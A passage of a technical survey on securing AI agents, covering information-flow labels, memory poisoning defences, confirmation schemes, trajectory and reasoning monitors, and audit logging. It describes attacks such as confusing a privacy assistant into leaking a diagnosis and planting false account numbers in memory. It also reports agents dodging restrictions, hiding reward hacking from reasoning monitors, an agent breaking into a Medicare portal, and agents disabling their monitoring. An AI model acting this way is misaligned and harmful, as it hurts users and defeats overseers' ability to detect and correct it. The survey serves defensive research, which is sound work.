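Monitoring also slows the agent down. A single command took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17–34% longer.

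### Tasks that depend on outside data

The strongest practical objection is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an agent may have good reason to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information, and that cautious restrictions can stop it from doing either.

With nobody to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. All the failures were among the 27 runs that combined untrusted and confidential data, of which it completed 6. It completed all 6 runs in which the data was untrusted but entirely public. An agent that researches public web pages may therefore lose little functionality under these policies, while one that answers outside email from a private mailbox will need a person to approve exceptions fairly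 often.

Some designs reduce the need for that person. FIDES's restricted answers let a little outside information influence the plan. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the quarantined model call tools as well, subject to label checks on what it has read. Neither design solves the banking tasks, where the file's instructions are supposed to determine the payment. Someone still has to decide that the agent should follow the file, either by endorsing it or by labelling its source as trusted beforehand.

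### Labels that spread too widely

A join can only make a label more restrictive, so labels accumulate as a task goes on, a problem known as label creep. One remedy is to divide the work among several agents so that sensitive data reaches only some of them. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 1,000 randomly generated tasks of 20 tool calls each, shared among five agents. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some.

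The way agents were connected affected how far sensitive labels spread. If all messages pass through one central agent, it picks up every label and passes them on. With 4 sensitive calls in a task, this arrangement exposed about 5 percentage points more of the calls to sensitive labels than direct links did. Using more agents slowed the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. However, linking every pair of agents directly takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and each link needs monitoring.

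Even the best arrangement couldn't stop the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. Their simulation used no language models, and it counted calls under a sensitive label as lost utility, although a policy might have allowed many of them.

Tracking more precisely which messages influenced an answer would also help. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that identifies these messages and regenerates the answer from them alone, so the new answer needs only their labels.

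### Whether a confused model can switch off the checks

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) criticises privacy defences in which the agent's own model decides whether a rule applies. In its main example, an assistant holds a man's mental health diagnosis and his ex-wife wants it. The assistant's prompt tells it to verify identity and consent whenever someone requests information, so the ex-wife avoids anything that looks like a request. In one attack, she invites the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, which leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items. In another, she asks it to tidy a list of true and false entries by deleting the false ones, so the remaining entries reveal the truth. This leaked 75.6%. A third attack, which split the request and the disclosure between email and a shared page, leaked 43.8%.

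In Costa and colleagues' design for FIDES, ordinary code checks the policy before it runs a call, and Microsoft also puts the check outside the model. Shim and colleagues therefore misdescribe FIDES when they say it has the same weakness because its language model performs all the policy enforcement. They didn't run FIDES against their attacks. With correct labels, the permitted-flow policy should block the shared document, because the ex-wife isn't a permitted reader of the diagnosis. The deletion attack is a better test, because the harness would stop it only if somebody had written a policy that treats deleting a line from a shared page as sending data to everyone who can see the page.

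Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, uses code to intercept every outgoing call. If the agent has read private records and the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the proposed message with those records and labels the message "safe" or "blocked". FlowSeal reduced leaks from the three attacks to between 0.5% and 2.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% it completed with the best prompt-based defence.

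FlowSeal therefore guarantees that the check happens, but still relies on a model to make the right decision. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that blocked every message to unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless requests. Even when the data's owner was willing to consent, the requester received the information only 32.7% of the time under FlowSeal, compared with 61–86% under the prompt-based defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

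### Influence through meaning

Information can affect an agent's actions without leaving recognisable text in them. The agent may paraphrase a web page or choose a different tool because of something it read. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which traces such influence in the records of finished runs. NeuroTaint checks whether what the agent later sent resembles what it read in wording or meaning. If it finds neither kind of similarity, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the tool call if the source had contained only neutral text.

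The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. In half of them, a source influenced a later action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Their version of FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

This comparison understates how well FIDES blocks attacks. The tested version looked for known paths from a source to an action, whereas the original labels the planner's whole context. A paraphrase of a text therefore inherits the text's label, as does any decision the planner makes after reading it. In one scenario, a poisoned search result gets the agent to upload its findings to an attacker's site. Cai and colleagues say FIDES misses this attack, but its trusted-action policy would block the upload because the search result had made the context untrusted.

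The criticism about false alarms is fairer. A context label can't distinguish a report that repeats a malicious page from one the agent merely wrote after reading the page. NeuroTaint can often tell them apart, which would help someone investigating an incident, but it can't replace the checks because it runs after the actions and its judgements can be wrong.

Cai and colleagues also identify a gap in any system whose labels exist only while the agent is running. In another scenario, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to memory and copies it into a report three days later. By then, nothing marks the forecast as confidential. Flowsh avoids this for files by storing each label with the file, and *SPA* (2026) keeps labels from one user query to the next.

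## Protecting memory that lasts between sessions

In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a supplier called Acme and remember the details. The account number on the invoice belongs to an attacker. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". This request comes from the real user and asks for an ordinary payment. It brings in no new outside text for a filter to scan, and a reviewer who checks the payment against the request finds that the user asked for it.

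The invoice may also contain a planted instruction, which can redirect the agent on Tuesday if the harness puts the stored text back into the model's context. But the account number alone is enough to cause harm, because an agent that ignores every planted instruction and takes all the right steps will still pay the wrong account.

Before the money is transferred, the agent writes the record, may merge it with others, retrieves it and acts on it. Each step can fail in a different way.

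### How outside text gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which agents write memories:

- The agent reads an explicit order to remember something.
- The developer's system message tells the agent to save whatever seems useful.
- The harness condenses a long session into memory.
- The agent turns a task it has finished into a reusable procedure.

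An attacker can exploit all four without access to the memory store. A filter may recognise the wording of a planted order to remember something, but a false fact that looks worth keeping, such as an account number, contains no such wording.

Dash and colleagues planted malicious content in material that two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, processed during ordinary tasks. They checked whether the malicious content reached the agents' memory, then opened a new session with a related question. Both agents ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

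| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content reached memory | 34.3% | 66.7% |
| False facts without an instruction reached memory | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| Stored content affected the later session | 17.4% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the writing and retrieval rates for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. The gap therefore comes largely from design, although both agents might behave differently with another model.

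Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found higher rates with five other memory systems and four models. Their attacks arrived as emails and calendar invitations, including one that falsely claimed a colleague's address had changed. About 98% got into memory, and they then changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average. None of the agents tested had a defence.

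### What filters miss

Dash and colleagues also tested four prompt injection defences on their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, detected 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It detected 84% of attacks with telltale wording but only 43% of those without. The other three defences detected between 23% and 52% of the attacks, and two of them flagged around half of the harmless texts.

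Retraining or adapting the defences for memory attacks raised CommandSans's detection rate from 52% to 61% and cut its false alarms from 45% to 9%, but PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 62%. The researchers conclude that these changes brought no meaningful improvement, which is fair for PromptArmor but too harsh for CommandSans.

A harness can also check each record when the agent saves it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such checks on 1,227 cases with ten models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They used three types of memory: intact passages, extracted facts and layered notes. Their attacks had three levels of difficulty:

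- **Direct:** One record contains an openly harmful claim, such as a false address for a company's software service.
- **Combined:** Several records look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.
- **Dormant:** A record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a month-end report.

The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's response matched the attacker's goal, averaged over the models.

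| Defence | Direct | Combined | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check when saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model judging each record when saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources when retrieving | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

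The consistency check reduced direct corruption by 89%, combined corruption by 56% and dormant corruption by 64%. It is still worth using against the harder attacks, but it is applied to each record before anyone knows which other records or which task that record will be used with. Preferring reliable sources at retrieval worked best against combined attacks, probably because those attacks fail if one piece is missing.

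To confirm that the planted records caused the harm, Gao and colleagues removed them from what the agent had retrieved and repeated the task. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct. Intact passages were the most vulnerable type of memory, and extracted facts were the least vulnerable. Records from tools or other agents did more damage than records from user input.

Acme's false account number is a direct attack in this scheme. A consistency check can't catch it if Monday's invoice is the first from Acme, because the memory contains no earlier account number to compare it with.

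### How merging strips the limits from a claim

Memory systems often rewrite conversations and older records into short facts, preferences and rules. This can remove the reason to be cautious about a claim, as when "an emailed invoice gives this as Acme's account" becomes "this is Acme's account". It can happen without an attacker, for example when the system records an assistant's suggestion as a decision the user never made.

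Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both conversations of each pair. In one, the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, such as a tool result or the assistant. Seven models then turned the conversations into memories, using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing systems such as Mem0 and Letta.

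In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority that its source didn't justify. The one exception, Mem0's classic instructions with GPT-5.5, dropped all 350 claims. On average, though, 17.8% of the claims gained unjustified authority, 8.2% kept their limits, and 74.0% never entered memory.

About two-thirds of the claims that entered memory lost their limits, so a system that remembers more may fail more often. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and required the models to keep it, the share of claims that gained authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the source and any endorsement reduced that share to 9.9%.

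Seven models acting as agents were also given the rewritten claims. They took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time and the matching authorised action 49.4% of the time. The rates were almost equal because the stored text was the same in both cases. Naming the source in the text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%, while attaching a separate label stating the record's authority reduced them to 5.8%.

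### Storing a trust label with each record

In the full system that Zhan and colleagues tested, a model identifies the message that supports each new memory, and code assigns a label based on who produced that message. A claim from the user can authorise an action, but a claim from the assistant or a tool serves only as information until the user approves it.

The agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with them. It completed about 40% of legitimate tasks either way. The true failure rate with labels could still be around 1%.

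No code blocked unauthorised actions, so the protection depended on the agent's model respecting the labels. The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent's model partly because it had done well in an earlier test. In the main comparison of agents, GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions even with correct labels. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add that an attacker can target the model that assigns the labels, since it reads untrusted text.

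To be useful, trust labels have to be assigned to each claim separately. Giving every memory the least trusted label found anywhere in its conversation would avoid the need for that model, but in the tests it reduced both authorised and unauthorised actions to 5.1%.

### Deciding what to admit and what to revoke

Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, screens records both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. In the middle of its three saving policies, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for future usefulness ($u$), reliability ($r$), how clearly it comes from a known source ($o$), and how much its type resembles an instruction ($t$). Code then computes

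$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \quad V = t(1-o),$$

and admits the record if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$.

An instruction from an untrusted sender has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, so $V = 0.8$ and the code rejects it. But contact information has $t = 0.1$, so $V$ can never exceed 0.1, whoever sent it. If the model also rates the record as essential, $U$ is at least 0.6 even at zero reliability, so this policy could admit the false change of address from the researchers' example. A plain fact has $t = 0$, so Acme's account number could pass the same way.

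The strictest policy suits these cases better because it checks whether a record could redirect communications or otherwise change the agent's behaviour. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the attack's success while preserving usefulness.

A memory system also needs a way to retire records that have become false. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests in which, once the facts had reversed, agents that kept every old record did worse than agents without memory. *TEPA* (2026) removes a contradicted record from active memory before retrieval and keeps it in an archive. Investigators can still find the record there, and the system can restore it if the change was a mistake.

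Revocation could help an attacker if any new record can replace an old one. For example, if the agent already has Acme's genuine account number, an invoice with a different number looks like an update, and revoking the older record would remove the evidence that something is wrong. A harness should therefore check that the source of the new record has the authority to replace the old one.

### Signed records and majority votes

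*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) argues that a filter that checks only a record's text can't guarantee security, because an attacker can write a false policy in the same style as a genuine one. SMSR therefore adds a cryptographic signature when the agent saves a record through its normal route, and ignores unsigned records at retrieval. An attacker without the secret key has at most a $2^{-256}$ chance of producing a valid signature.

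This guarantee covers records that someone inserts directly into the database. It doesn't cover the Acme invoice, because the agent itself saves the invoice and SMSR signs it. A signature only proves how a record entered memory, so a signed record can still contain false information.

SMSR uses random sampling to defend against malicious records that are signed. In the main setting, it retrieves 20 records, draws five at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label determines which answer the user receives.

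If one of the 20 records is malicious, the probability that a sample leaves it out is

$$p = \frac{\binom{19}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = 0.75.$$

Assuming the worst case, in which every sample containing the record produces a malicious answer, the probability of at least three malicious answers is

$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}(1-p)^i p^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%.$$

In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, below the bound. But the bound rises to 40.2% with two malicious records and 68.4% with three, so an attacker who can save several records can defeat most of the protection.

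The bound also depends on judging answers accurately. Each test scenario had a known correct answer and a known malicious one, which a deployed system wouldn't normally have. The proof also assumes that a malicious answer needs three votes to win, but with three possible labels, two votes can tie for first place.

An uncertified method based on A-MemGuard, which compares answers with and without memory, let through only 3.8% of attacks in the same setting. SMSR's advantage is that it has a stated worst case, but it requires five answers per question and reduces correct answers to harmless questions from 90% to 85%. It also works poorly when a fact appears in only one record. Three-quarters of the samples would omit Acme's invoice, leaving the agent with no account to pay.

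### Planning without reading the stored data

*SPA* keeps stored data away from the model that decides what to do. Each request goes through five steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, the list of tools and short descriptions of earlier results. It does not receive the results themselves.
2. The model writes a complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a quarantined model interpret some text, show something to the user, branch, or loop.
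3. A checker works out the label of every value in the plan and compares it with what each tool may accept. If a tool call breaks the policy, the checker rejects the whole plan.
4. Ordinary code runs the approved plan exactly as written.
5. The harness stores each result with its label and the planner's description of what the result represents.

A request ends when the checker rejects its plan. If the planner could try again, it might keep changing an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it.

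On Monday, the harness stores the invoice with an untrusted label. On Tuesday, the planner reads a description showing that the invoice details are available, and writes a plan to retrieve them, extract the account number and make the payment. An instruction planted in the invoice can't influence this plan because the planner never reads the invoice. The account number keeps its untrusted label, so if the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan before any payment is made.

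The checker would also reject the plan if the invoice were genuine, and rejections like this explain most of the drop in completed tasks. *SPA* measures this drop on AgentDojo-MQ, which splits AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, where later requests rely on earlier results. GPT-5.4-nano did the planning.

| What the planner sees | Label checks | Utility without an attack | Attack success |
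|---|---|---|---|
| Stored results | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

With the checks on, about 45% of runs ended in a rejection. Most rejected plans would have passed one tool's output to another that required more trusted input, as many ordinary tasks do.

*SPA* can block legitimate actions partly because it sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's arguments. For example, an untrusted payment note could block a payment to a trusted account. *SPA* suggests setting a separate requirement for each argument, which FIDES already allows. It also suggests labelling individual fields and raising a value's trust after an explicit check.

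Hiding the stored results reduced performance much less. When an earlier request had produced the necessary result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The effect varied by task. Utility on banking tasks fell from 81.3% to 56.2% when the planner couldn't read stored results, while utility on travel tasks rose.

The table shows little about how much security the label checks add, because attack success was already 0.3% without them. In two of the successes recorded with the checks on, the checker had rejected the plan. The attack mainly planted instructions in tool results, which *SPA* acknowledges is a weak test of delayed poisoning. *SPA* leaves attacks based on false values, such as a false account number for Acme, to future work, although label checks matter most against these attacks.

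### Asking the user to confirm a remembered value

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets the user approve an untrusted value so that the task can continue. The agent can plan with placeholders for untrusted records, but it can't read a record until the user confirms it. For example, before Acme's account number can reach the payment tool, a confirmation screen shows the number, where it came from and the user's original instruction.

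PerMIT has two guarantees for a single user, and the researchers checked the proofs by computer in the language Lean. The first, which covers actions, is that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool must be either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool.

The second guarantee covers the agent's decisions. Consider two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that start from the same visible state and have the same user inputs, timing and random choices, but different untrusted memories. If $D$ is everything the interface displays, including the decisions made there, and $B$ is the agent's behaviour, then

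$$D(\rho_1) = D(\rho_2) \implies B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2).$$

Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only by changing something on the display. Both guarantees assume that the source labels are correct, that nobody can alter stored records, and that the screen shows values accurately.

Neither guarantee covers whether the user's decision is right. A confirmation also applies to later uses of the same value with the same tool, whatever the task, date or other arguments. Confirming Acme's account for one payment wouldn't by itself stop the agent from sending a different amount to the same account next month.

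Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted record stays dormant until a later session. Without a defence, attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, depending on the model and memory system. With PerMIT and a language model making the confirmation decisions, no attacks succeeded on any of the four models tested. Attacks succeeded only 0–10% of the time even when the screen automatically accepted every request, so the confirmation decisions had few attacks left to stop. The researchers haven't yet tested attacks that adapt to the model making those decisions.

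The model that makes confirmation decisions can also interfere with legitimate work. On Kimi-K2.5, the main utility score was 90% with perfect confirmation decisions but only 50% when a small Qwen model made them.

PerMIT can pool confirmations so that users don't all have to review the same shared record. Under one set of assumptions about reviewer accuracy, Jiang and colleagues prove that a poisoned record has at most a 0.9% chance per attempt of gaining the community's trust. The risk is higher when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The computer-checked proofs cover only the single-user system.

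The outcome of the Acme payment depends on whether the user can recognise a false account number. A user who has paid Acme before could compare the number with an old bank statement. A new customer would have to contact Acme by another route, because the confirmation screen can show only that the number came from the invoice.

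## Monitoring, logging and undoing what an agent does

If the user confirms the wrong account for Acme, the payment goes out even though every check worked as designed. Somebody then has to notice the mistake, trace it back to Monday's invoice and recover what they can. Their success depends largely on what the harness recorded before anyone knew of the problem.

### Monitoring whole trajectories

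A classifier that approves single actions evaluates one tool call at a time. A trajectory monitor reads the record of a run, either while the agent is working or afterwards, and rates how worrying the whole run is. It can connect steps that look harmless separately and detect omissions, such as failing to make a backup before a deletion. A check on tool calls would miss an omission because there is no call to check. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding benchmark on which agents omitted required actions more often than they took forbidden ones. Off-the-shelf models missed at least half of the violations in coding and command-line runs.

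OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. When the company described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. The monitor received everything the agent had read, along with the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It detected, among other things, agents calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and agents trying to upload files to the public internet.

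Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's own testers were provoking the agents. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. Assuming 20 million trajectories, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000. At the 10% false alarm limit that Pramod and colleagues used in their benchmark, it would have raised about two million false alarms, far more than any team could read.

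OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams review the alerts, and a person sees the more serious ones within 30 minutes. That is quick for human review, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. The monitor reports actions only after they have happened. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run. Its false alarms would then interrupt legitimate work, so a developer might let it pause a run only for the most severe alerts and report the rest.

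These figures don't measure how much the monitor misses. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't. But employees report only what they notice, which probably excludes the subtlest cases. A model that monitors copies of itself may also share their blind spots. Partly for this reason, OpenAI runs several monitors over each trajectory, including older models.

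### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent makes the program return the expected answer for that test alone. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. The edit may look like an ordinary repair, but the agent may have written in its reasoning that it couldn't find the fault and decided to satisfy the test instead.

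In *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, OpenAI researchers tested how much access to an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. They gave GPT-4o a prompt describing what to look for and had it monitor a stronger model on coding tasks. When GPT-4o had access to the stronger model's reasoning, it detected reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

A developer who finds such admissions may want to penalise them in training, but the model can then earn a better score either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning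 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the same training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks among them rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining.

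This was one small run, and it didn't produce a production model. Still, in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A model's reasoning can become less informative even without a misplaced penalty. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. A model's architecture can also make its reasoning less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly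 outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Whatever a model works out that way may never appear as text.

An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a problem. A monitor also needs to see the agent's actions and their results, because clean reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Developers can repeat Google's measurement on each new model by finding shortcuts from the solutions themselves and counting how many appear in the reasoning.

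### The Medicare breach

When an agent's run goes wrong, weeks can also pass before anyone looks at the record. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

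| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

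OpenAI found the incident through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI had therefore kept enough records to reconstruct the run, and most of the delay came from nobody examining them in time. OpenAI's published monitoring figures cover internal coding traffic, so they may not include an agent researching medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get into another body's data, which would have given a live monitor an early sign.

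OpenAI then took at least 29 days to report an incident it had already documented. It sent the report to an inbox for public tips, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours. A developer whose agents can reach outside systems needs to decide beforehand who will contact a system's owner after an intrusion, and how quickly.

### Why a complete transcript may not explain a failure

Finding a failed run is easier than finding the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, and that some methods did worse than random guessing.

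The 14.2% comes from the best of three initial methods, and newer ones do better. Shah and Kathrotia single out DeFA, which traces dependencies between events backwards from the failure. Part of the difficulty is that the last error visible in the logs is often only where the damage surfaced. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against mistaking it for the cause. In the Acme case, a transcript of Tuesday's session contains a request, a retrieved account number and a payment, but no error. The mistake happened on Monday, when the agent saved an unverified number.

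Ordinary logs also leave out facts an investigator needs. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers ran existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events, such as "no payment before an approval". The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. Without that information, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action, and it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

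### What to record at each boundary

Shah and Kathrotia's design, published in November 2026, has the harness write a record whenever information moves between the agent's context, its session history, its persistent memory and the outside world. They count eight such transfers: reading a result, assembling the context, compacting it, writing a memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back and delegating to another agent. For the Acme payment, the records would include the following:

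| What the harness records | In the Acme case | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source and label of each piece of text | The account number came from an emailed invoice | Where the false number entered |
| Contents before and after a rewrite | Merging dropped the words "according to the invoice" | When the claim lost its limits |
| Approvals and how often the agent has used each | The user confirmed one payment to this account | Whether the agent had permission |
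| Time, from the harness's clock | The confirmation came before the payment | Whether the order of events was right |
| Identifiers of saved states | The harness restored Tuesday morning's files | Whether an attempt to undo the run was complete |

The harness has to write these records itself, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness also can't rely on source labels inside a tool's output, since an attacker can fake them. In the study with the replayed logs, a single planted line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this.

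To reveal tampering, the design links the records in a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. If $r_n$ is the $n$-th record, its code is

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of text. Changing an old record changes its code and every later one, so the chain no longer matches. Someone who can rewrite the entire store could recompute all the codes, and Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't cover an operator who does this. Keeping a copy of the latest code elsewhere would expose it.

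The agent must not be able to change the log store. This is a practical concern because OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its monitoring systems while carrying out routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### The test with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia compared their records with two simpler logs on 240 runs. Half of the runs were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a summary that dropped a user's constraint, a merged memory that gained authority, or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback. The standard trace in the table follows OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for recording what software does.

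| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code and a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Code alone missed only the cases where a summary lost a constraint through paraphrase, because there was no missing identifier to detect. The researchers also tested how removing parts of the record affected accuracy in locating the responsible step. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links that trace each piece of text to its source, to 65.0% without approvals and the identifiers of saved server states, and to 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite.

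The 98.3% isn't comparable with the 14.2% from Who&When. The researchers injected faults at the same transfers that their records describe, so the test mainly confirms that the records contain the information needed to find those faults. Real failures may begin somewhere nobody thought to record, such as when the model makes a poor decision based on correct information. The ablations are more convincing because they compare versions of the same log on the same faults.

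Recording text takes little time or storage. Seven of the eight kinds of transfer took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to record, and the eighth, compaction, took 82, excluding any checks by a model. A thousand records take up about half a megabyte. Archiving screenshots from an agent that works through a graphical interface can take gigabytes.

Privacy is a harder problem. The records point to full transcripts, which may contain private emails, so Shah and Kathrotia keep the transcripts in a store with restricted access. They also require the harness to keep the source conversation as long as any memory derived from it exists. Otherwise, an investigator who traces Acme's account number back to Monday would find a pointer to a deleted file. A company that promises to delete conversations after 30 days would have to delete the memories too, or accept that it can no longer trace where they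 came from.

### When agents fail to check one another

Adding a second agent to check the first may not be a safe substitute for keeping records. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams can be less safe than a single agent, even when developers have trained every member to behave safely. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

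The paper takes the idea from research on people. Darley and Latané's 1968 bystander studies examined why witnesses to an emergency may fail to help when others are present, and Vaughan's 1996 account of the *Challenger* disaster described a similar failure in an organisation. Agents may not fail for the same reasons, but the resemblance suggested what to test. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team.

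Faults also spread further as more agents handle the work in turn, according to experiments that Shah and Kathrotia cite. In another benchmark, agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error message, because they trusted the data. An agent that receives Acme's account number from a colleague has even less reason to question it than the agent that read the invoice. If the harness passes along the number's source and trust label when one agent delegates to another, the receiving agent can at least check those.

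### Why deleting messages doesn't undo a run

When a run goes wrong, the simplest response is to remove the bad turns from the conversation and continue from an earlier point. This changes what the model reads next, but the agent's effects are spread over several places:

- **Files and programs:** Anything the agent changed or started on the computer remains.
- **Outside systems:** Emails and payments have already gone out.
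- **Persistent memory:** A record saved during the deleted turns can return in a later session.
- **The server running the model:** Calculations from the deleted text may still be in use.

The server is the least obvious place where deleted text can leave traces. It keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so that they don't have to be recomputed. If the harness deletes a message but the server keeps those results, the message can still influence the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which leftover cache data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. The study found that rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

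The problem occurs only when a server session keeps its cache after the harness abandons a line of work, so many products may never encounter it. Companies that rent a model through a commercial interface often can't inspect the cache. In that case, Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the company's harness record that the cache can't be inspected and, after a rollback, resend the whole prompt without relying on any saved state.

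### Checkpoints and staged actions

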